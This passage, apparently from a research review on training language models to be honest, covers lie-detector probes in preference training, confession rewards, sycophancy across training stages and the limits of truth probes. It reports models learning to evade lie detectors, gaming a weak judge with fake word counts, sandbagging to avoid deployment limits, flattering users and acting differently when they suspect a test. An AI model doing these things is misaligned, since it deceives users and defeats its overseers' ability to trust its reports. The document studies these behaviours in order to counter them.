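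The researchers fitted a probe to a model's activations on 5% of the examples, using expert labels, and used it as a lie detector for the rest. They simulated cheap labellers who prefer the deceptive reply unless the detector flags it, in which case an expert reviews it. An undetected lie scores 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12%.

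If the detector caught a share p of lies at random, a lie would earn on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than the reward for telling the truth whenever p is above one-third, so a detector that caught half of all lies would be good enough. In practice, the detector had to be much better. A detector's misses follow patterns, and reinforcement learning can exploit them just as it can exploit the predictable mistakes of careful raters.

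The table gives three examples from Cundy and Gleave, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in different ways:

| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected, but increasing the penalty brought deception towards zero.

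With DPO, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to exploration, because only GRPO samples new answers from the model during training. They recommend using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, limiting exploration, keeping the model close to an honest starting model, and checking for evasion with a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

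### Larger models and false alarms

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They found less undetected deception in larger models, although larger models might be expected to be better at finding the detector's gaps. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

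Larger reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies better. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that larger models offset this by starting out more honest, since training kept each model close to where it started. Reinforcement learning that moves a model further from its starting point might not give the same result.

Some of the remaining deception may come from the simulated labels, which mark even a detected lie as the preferred reply about 12% of the time. The first stage of training imitates the preferred replies, so even a perfect detector would leave some lies among the examples.

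False alarms were a bigger practical problem. They were rare when the detector's training examples resembled the replies it had to check. But when the researchers trained detectors on the MASK benchmark and set them to catch 90% of lies in the new dataset, the detectors for Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. In another test, a detector trained on other models' replies flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful replies at strict settings.

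In the standard procedure, experts review flagged replies, so a false alarm wastes their time. A cheaper version skips this review and gives every flagged reply −1, which penalizes truthful replies flagged by mistake. It still produced similar rates of undetected deception, roughly 10% to 20% with detectors that caught at least 90% of lies. This result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't measure how the training affected the model's broader abilities.

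In both studies, the detector influenced only the preference labels. A developer could also subtract the detector's score directly from the reward during reinforcement learning. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues found that this can teach a model to evade the detector, but that a strong enough limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, or a suitable weight on the detector's score, prevents this evasion.

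### Rewarding a separate confession

A model may have information about faults in its answer that no outside detector can find. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the model for reporting them. After answering, the model receives a prompt for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

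The confession's judge can also make mistakes, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting a fault can still earn the highest reward. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more. If denying the cheat would fool the confession's judge half the time, admitting it earns more than denying it when the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model only has to point to what it did and the judge only has to check that.

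OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to print the requested number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

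In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed instructions. If it had broken an instruction in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit one violation in five.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to say plainly that it had failed to meet an objective. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) in a setting where a high score would stop the model's deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that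 it was trying to keep its score below the limit, a motive that a developer would particularly want to know.

The argument for confessions is weaker when a fault is both hard to notice and hard to explain. Suppose the judge would discover a hidden fault only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand and reject a truthful admission 10% of the time. Hiding the fault then succeeds 99% of the time, while admitting it succeeds only 90%. A model could also admit a small mistake and leave out a serious one. Developers could give larger rewards for admitting serious faults, but the judge would still have to understand the admission.

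Confessions don't require a reference answer, so developers can add them to many kinds of training. OpenAI presents them as a way to reveal bad behaviour. They don't prevent a false answer from reaching the user, so anyone who reads the main answer without the confession is still misled.

According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. That could be a serious limitation for models like the prosecutors, which accepted many of their own fabrications as true and would presumably leave them out of a confession. Training in detection might help, because it taught the prosecutors to recognise evidence they had invented, although it didn't stop them from inventing it. A separately rewarded confession would then give them a reason to report it. Neither group tested the two methods together.

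## What released models and their training checkpoints show

A released model has gone through every stage of training, so testing it can show whether an effect remains at the end. But developers usually change several things at once and rarely publish a comparison that isolates one change.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

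OpenAI blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), and gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

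Adding a reward can make flattery score higher than correction even if the existing reward stays the same. In an invented example, the primary reward gives a correction 1 and a flattering reply 0.5, while user ratings give the correction 0.4 and the flattery 0.9. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the correction scores 0.88 and the flattery 0.58. If the primary reward's weight drops to 40%, the flattery scores higher, at 0.74 to the correction's 0.64. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or describe a model trained without the user ratings, so its explanation is plausible but hard to check.

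Most of OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Their response is unsurprising, because such trials are partly measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response.

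Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, much like the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested. Restoring the old model fixed the immediate problem but provided no evidence about whether these changes work.

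### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish system cards, reports on a model's testing and safety, with many of their releases. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy and hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing replies became slightly more common, which could be a mild overcorrection.

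More detailed figures are available for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in its *System Card* (2026). *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that card, compares the model with the best earlier Claude result on each test:

| Test | Best earlier result | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 100Q-Hard | About 41% | 60.1% |
| Correct answers, SimpleQA Verified | About 46% | 70.2% |
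| Honesty about false premises | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Honesty about missing context | 80.8% | 93.8% |
| Honesty under pressure, MASK | 95.4% | 95.4% |

The model knew far more than its predecessors but was no more honest under pressure, although a score of 95.4% left little room to improve. Such a high score from a very capable model also suggests that more training compute doesn't have to lead to the lower honesty that Ren and colleagues observed in early 2025.

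Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). The drop could come from better rewards, different examples or a more capable model, but it is hard to tell which. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of the November 2026 card.

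OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so it would be hard to attribute a difference in honesty between those models to a new safety method.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

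OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related behaviour, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it. The card also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. This matters for truthful reporting because a model that tells the truth only when it expects to be graded is still seeking approval. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, but this is one commentator's impression.

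### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses its AA-Omniscience test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics to measure how models behave when they don't know an answer. The test penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, and gives zero for admitting uncertainty, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains. TruthRL used the same values as training rewards. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

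In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Of the 47 questions in every 100 that it didn't answer correctly, it answered about 41 wrongly and declined about 6. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had lower accuracy but the same hallucination rate, so the newer model was no more likely to decline a question it couldn't answer correctly.

Hallucination rates varied widely among the 40 models tested. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were both 39% accurate, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. This means GPT-5.1 answered about 49 of every 100 questions wrongly, and Grok 4 about 39. Claude 4.1 Opus was 36% accurate and had one of the lowest hallucination rates.

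Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how often they bluff, but these scores don't show which part of their training caused the difference. A model can also get a low bluffing rate by declining questions it could have answered.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

A few developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training. Researchers can test the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the versions saved after SFT and after preference training.

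Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three tests:

- **SycEval** measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question as the user's rebuttals become more forceful.
- **The opinion test**, by Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with a user who has described their views. A neutral model would score 50%.
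- **ELEPHANT**, by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), measures flattery and excessive deference in personal advice.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, an RLVR stage came between preference training and the final model.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
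| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues emphasise that every SFT model already scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. That figure understates preference training's effect on the opinion test, where a neutral score is 50%. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 points above after preference training, so preference training accounts for about a sixth of the 42.0 points.

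RLVR produced the largest late increase, adding 11.7 points to OLMo 3's opinion score. Checking answers to some questions evidently doesn't stop a model from becoming more sycophantic on others.

The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's activations when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They measured how strongly each dataset activated this direction. In two of the three model families, SFT and preference examples activated it to a similar degree on average. But training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

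This is weaker evidence against preference data than it seems. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, and the chosen replies scored higher in all three families. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect a positive tone.

### Firm answers and movable ones

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly:

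lead = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, for a lead of 1.1. After post-training, it gives them 98% and 1%, for a lead of 4.6. A push of 2 could change the base model's answer but would be too small to change the post-trained model's, even though the user's claim influences both equally.

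Post-training made the models much firmer, increasing the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20. A model can therefore appear less sycophantic because it has become more certain, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

Claims in the prompt already influenced base models, which gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons across all the model families and datasets, and the base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Credibility accounted for only part of the effect, since merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement.

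The tendency to give in when a user disagrees mostly appeared after pretraining. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept a correct answer. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they had held most firmly.

Naming a wrong alternative was even more effective at getting models to change their answers. Post-trained models adopted the alternative on 61% to 100% of questions when the user named it after the model had answered, but on only 12% to 52% when the user made the same claim before asking the question. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, but the released version of Qwen2.5 kept about three-quarters of its own, so post-training doesn't always produce this degree of compliance.

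### Whether preference data is the main source

The two studies appear to disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues measured a SycEval score of 59.0% for Llama 3.1, the base of Tülu 3, while Yao and colleagues found that it usually kept its answers after a bare objection. The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference, because SycEval's rebuttals include justifications and citations. In Yao and colleagues' test, the model changed its answer on about half the questions when the user named an alternative. Base models also produce more malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

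Both studies found that sycophancy was well established by the end of SFT and that preference training could increase or reduce it. In Yao and colleagues' tests, DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to a bare objection and OLMo 2 more likely. The SycEval scores show the same pattern for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3.

There is still good evidence that preference rewards can cause sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user helped predict which replies raters chose, and the GPT-4o update became more sycophantic after OpenAI added users' ratings. Yao and colleagues cite Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that yielding to challenges grew mainly during preference training. But Yao and colleagues also cite Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

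Both results are consistent with the theory of amplification, because the effect it predicts depends on which answers receive more reward. Preference data doesn't look like the main source in these open models, but it may matter more in a product that a developer keeps training on users' ratings. Preference training may also have affected the open models indirectly, because AI models that had already gone through it wrote a sizable portion of the open models' SFT data.

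A developer who works only on the preference stage would therefore start too late. The SFT data could include the mix of examples that Ma and colleagues tried, in which a model resists pressure but accepts evidence. The developer would still need to test again after every later stage. Yao and colleagues describe a model that would keep firm answers when an objection came without evidence, trust credible sources more than discredited ones, and yield more readily when it was unsure. Each of these behaviors appeared in some checkpoints, but no checkpoint showed all three.

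### Flattery in personal advice

Advice about a family quarrel has no answer key, so Cheng and colleagues compared the replies of 11 models with replies that people had written to the same requests. GPT-4o scored both. These are the averages for 3,027 requests for advice:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
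| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

These gaps don't prove that the models were untruthful, because sympathy is sometimes appropriate and strangers may offer too little of it. A test with paired stories gives better evidence. It used 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the poster, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o then retold each story from the other party's perspective. When asked for a simple verdict, the models told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of cases on average.

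The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, so the withdrawn update can't explain its result. Some retellings may have changed the facts enough to justify a different verdict, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences between models judging the same stories.

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a model with minimal sycophancy, but on another part of the benchmark it accepted users' unsupported assumptions in about 95% of cases, the highest rate among the 11 models. Users made these assumptions in statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

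Doing well on factual tests doesn't guarantee doing well on ELEPHANT. GPT-4o was among the more sycophantic models on ELEPHANT and Gemini was the least, while an earlier study using SycEval had found the reverse. Cheng and colleagues also tested Llama models after adjusting their activations to favour truthful answers. The 8-billion-parameter model was about as flattering as before. The 70-billion-parameter model validated users 18 percentage points more often than people did, down from 56. But it accepted users' framing almost as often as before, and it sided with both parties in 62% of the paired stories, down from 67%.

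Training directly on advice worked better for some behaviours. The researchers used DPO to train the smaller Llama model to validate users where people had done so and not where they hadn't. On requests for advice, it went from validating users 59 points more often than people did to 12 points less often. The same method barely changed how often the model accepted a user's framing. Because there were no correct answers to train on, the method used people's behaviour as the target, so the model learns when strangers tend to offer sympathy, whether or not they are right.

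Accepting a user's framing may need a different remedy from validating the user, because it seems to have a different origin. In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, preferred replies to requests for advice were more likely than rejected ones to validate the user (38% against 33%), but no more likely to accept the user's framing. Yang and colleagues found that acceptance of framing was already high in base models, while validation jumped during SFT. Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching models to ask for missing context. For example, if a user is sure they can do a job, the model could ask about their qualifications. Asking every time would annoy users, and it is still unclear how a model should decide when to ask.

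## What would show that training changed a representation

A model's answers can't show whether training changed what the network represents or only what it says. Researchers look for that difference in the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads and writes. But "the network represents truth" could mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another:

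1. A researcher can decode from the activations whether a statement is true.
2. The network uses the decoded signal to produce its answers.
3. The signal's function is to track truth.
4. The signal's function is to track what raters accept.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market to show that information can be decoded from a network that doesn't use it. A relative can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or buy shares based on them. Similarly, a probe, the simple classifier that researchers fit to activations, may extract accurate information that the network itself doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from work by Harding. A pattern of activations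 represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

### Where a signal gets its content

On an informational theory of content, a state represents what it reliably correlates with. But most states correlate with several things. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which also takes them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. The magnets' alignment correlates with both the direction of north and the direction of safe water, and correlation alone can't determine which one it represents.

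In function-based theories, a state represents what evolution or learning has given it the function of indicating. In Ruth Millikan's version, a signal's content is the condition that had to hold for its use to succeed. The bacteria's magnets steered them down, and they survived because the water there held little oxygen, so the magnets represent the direction of low-oxygen water. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would steer these bacteria up to the surface, and the signal would be wrong. Dretske held that a state can acquire such a function through learning, when it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

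Suppose pretraining gives a network a signal that is high for true statements, because distinguishing true from false helps to predict text. Training on rater approval then strengthens the connection between this signal and the model's answers. If raters are nearly always right, the signal correlates with the same facts as before. But training now rewards answers because raters accept them, and truth matters only because raters usually accept true answers. On a function-based theory, the signal might now represent acceptability instead of truth, and a probe tested on ordinary facts would show no difference.

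Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) that the goal of a training process doesn't determine how a system reaches it. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more offspring, yet people track the truth in at least some areas, as a by-product. Their argument is aimed at sceptics who infer that a model can't have beliefs because it is trained to predict the next word, an inference that Goldstein and Levinstein also reject. It applies just as well to training for approval, since a network could track truth as a means to approval and adjust for the raters' mistakes in a later step.

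Any argument based on the reward alone fails because of this objection. Two networks with identical weights respond identically to every input, whatever their histories, so a difference in function that existed only in a network's past would never affect a user. A defender of the function-based view can reply that a signal's function depends on how it contributed to the reward, and that this contribution may have changed, but the networks would still respond identically. The useful question is therefore how the signal behaves when the true answer differs from the one raters approve.

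### A translator and a simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two models that training might produce. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Developers also train it to answer questions, using labels from people who watch the video. One possible model is a direct translator, which converts the network's own information into an answer. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

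The table gives each one's answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | The diamond in place | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give different answers only in the tampered-camera case. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 980 right. The translator matches 980 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the 20 mistakes are removed, both match every remaining label, so training still doesn't favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would then produce.

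A developer could stage a theft with a tampered camera and ask whether the diamond is still there. If the network has information about the theft, a "yes" points to a simulator. Without that information, an honest translator would also say "yes". In this example the network does have it, because it couldn't otherwise have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond. A "no" is good evidence of an honest translator only if the developer keeps staged thefts out of training. Otherwise, the network could learn to simulate a better-informed person, such as the developer.

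For a language model, the equivalent is a statement that raters get wrong and the model gets right when asked neutrally. In the peach example, a translator with the right information answers California, while a simulator answers Georgia, as the rater would. The simulator may still have the right information in its activations, so finding it with a probe doesn't rule out a simulator.

### What a probe may have learned instead of truth

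Researchers usually fit truth probes to statements that people have labelled, so probes face the same ambiguity. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the statements must be uncontroversial for the labels to be reliable. On such statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and many other properties, so a probe that detected any of them would look accurate.

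In their own tests, they found that probes failed on negated statements. They fitted the probes to the activations of LLaMA 30b on simple statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements that weren't in the training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to between 53% and 60%.

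A method that needs no labels did no better. It looks for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%, usually because the probe had learned to detect which sentence contained a negation. Better data might prevent that mistake, but consistency still couldn't single out truth, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite also add up to 1.

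Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer a partial reply on negation. A network processes text in a series of layers, and they fitted a probe at each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled both. So a failure at one layer doesn't mean that the whole network lacks a general truth signal. The failure in early layers doesn't fully explain the one Levinstein and Herrmann found, though, because they probed layers near the end of their network.

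Other replies concern whether the network uses the signal that a probe detects. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, shifted a network's activations for a premise along a probe's direction. Their results suggest that this affects where a related conclusion falls along the same direction, as it should if the network reasons with the signal. But irrelevant context often changed the probes' readings too. Corona Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence across rewordings and negations, uniformity across subjects, and use. They found strong sensitivity to truth in large models, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did.

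These replies make it more plausible that networks contain and use signals related to truth. They don't rule out that the signals track common belief instead, and Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

### A perfect probe that inverts

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can mislead someone studying the effects of training. In a game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies.

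The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks cases backwards. In conversations with rivals, this probe's AUROC was 0.006. A second probe, fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the network had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

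With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always identical, so the data can't determine which of the two the probe learns. With a rival they are opposites, which means that

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the required answer = 1

The probe that scored 0.006 for the true bit therefore scored 0.994 for the required answer. Adding training examples in which the two differ separates them, but a developer can do this only with examples already known to be deceptive. The second probe also had about twice as much data. The prompt stated the bit, so that probe may have read a copy of what the prompt said.

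To test whether the model was only copying the bit, Jayabahu made it infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit, the probe found nothing through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence that the model computed the bit, although the models in this version deceived rivals on only some trials.

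### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher can compare a network before and after training by fitting a probe beforehand and applying it unchanged afterwards, which tests whether the old readout still works. Fitting a new probe after training instead tests whether any readout of that type works now.

Jayabahu compared refitted and frozen probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals and doing no training between measurements. Probes refitted for each of 14 wordings, using only conversations with allies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. If the comparison had been between two training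 checkpoints, the refitted probe's scores could have been mistaken for evidence of a large change in the network when it was the probe that had changed.

Frozen probes can mislead in the opposite way. A probe fitted to the stated bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. If a frozen probe fails after training and a refitted one succeeds, the information is still present, but the network may encode it along a different direction.

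The angle between the two probes' directions can also be misleading. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity, which measures that angle, explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. A version that gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary explained 98%. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes can point in quite different directions and still classify statements in nearly the same way.

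### When a true statement breaks expectations

Ying and colleagues also found that probes fitted to detect falsehoods in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model transferred well among five kinds of statement, including empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. For a harder test, they paired true and false statements with a prompt asking the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user would now expect falsehoods.

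If a probe fitted to ordinary statements tracks only truth, it should rank the dishonest-person data backwards and score near 0. If it tracks only whether a statement meets the user's expectation, it should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither account. A probe fitted to the dishonest-person data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is closer to what a signal for truth would produce but still far from a clear result.

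This test separates truth from the answer a user has requested, but not from what the user believes, because someone who asks a model to play a liar knows that the statements will be false. Another of their datasets comes closer to testing that. A user who claims expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, answers a science question, and the model's response counts as a lie if it switches from its earlier answer to the user's. Ordinary truth probes did little better than guessing on this dataset too.

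Poor transfer doesn't prove that a network has no general truth signal. A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each one, but such a probe can add up several narrow signals that the network itself never combines. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model, most of the narrow directions increased the ratio of the probability of correct answers to that of wrong ones, by about 5% on average. The general direction reduced that ratio by about 7%. The general signal may therefore help researchers detect lies even if the network doesn't use it to answer questions.

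Truth probes also have no false statement to detect when a model misleads by saying only true things. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead this way.

### Changing the signal

To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers change its activations and see whether its answers change. They can remove the signal (ablation), strengthen or weaken it (steering), or copy activations from one run into another (patching). In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), copying late-layer activations from a plain question into a run where the user had stated an opinion reduced sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%. Copying activations in the opposite direction raised its sycophancy to 47%. This is good evidence that those activations affect sycophancy, but they also carry the user's opinion and everything else that differs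 between the prompts, so the experiment can't show that a truth signal caused the change.

Ablating a few components is a more specific test. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked attention heads by how strongly they responded to users' mistakes and to false statements. In 12 open models, many of the same heads came top in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed about the same (69% before and 70% after). Those heads evidently help the model avoid agreeing with mistaken users, but it doesn't need them to judge a statement on its own.

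Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In 70-billion-parameter models, removing the shared heads had no comparable effect, although other interventions on them did. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, where other components take over, so a signal can matter even when removing it changes nothing.

Steering can fail for different reasons. In the game with allies and rivals, pushing the trained Gemma model along the perfect probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that had only been told to deceive, the worse probe's direction changed answers more than the better probe's did. Even a large effect wouldn't have proved much, since the same push on every trial may just favour the answer "1". In a convincing test, steering has to make the model call true statements true and false ones false, rather than say "true" more often.

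### Placebo training

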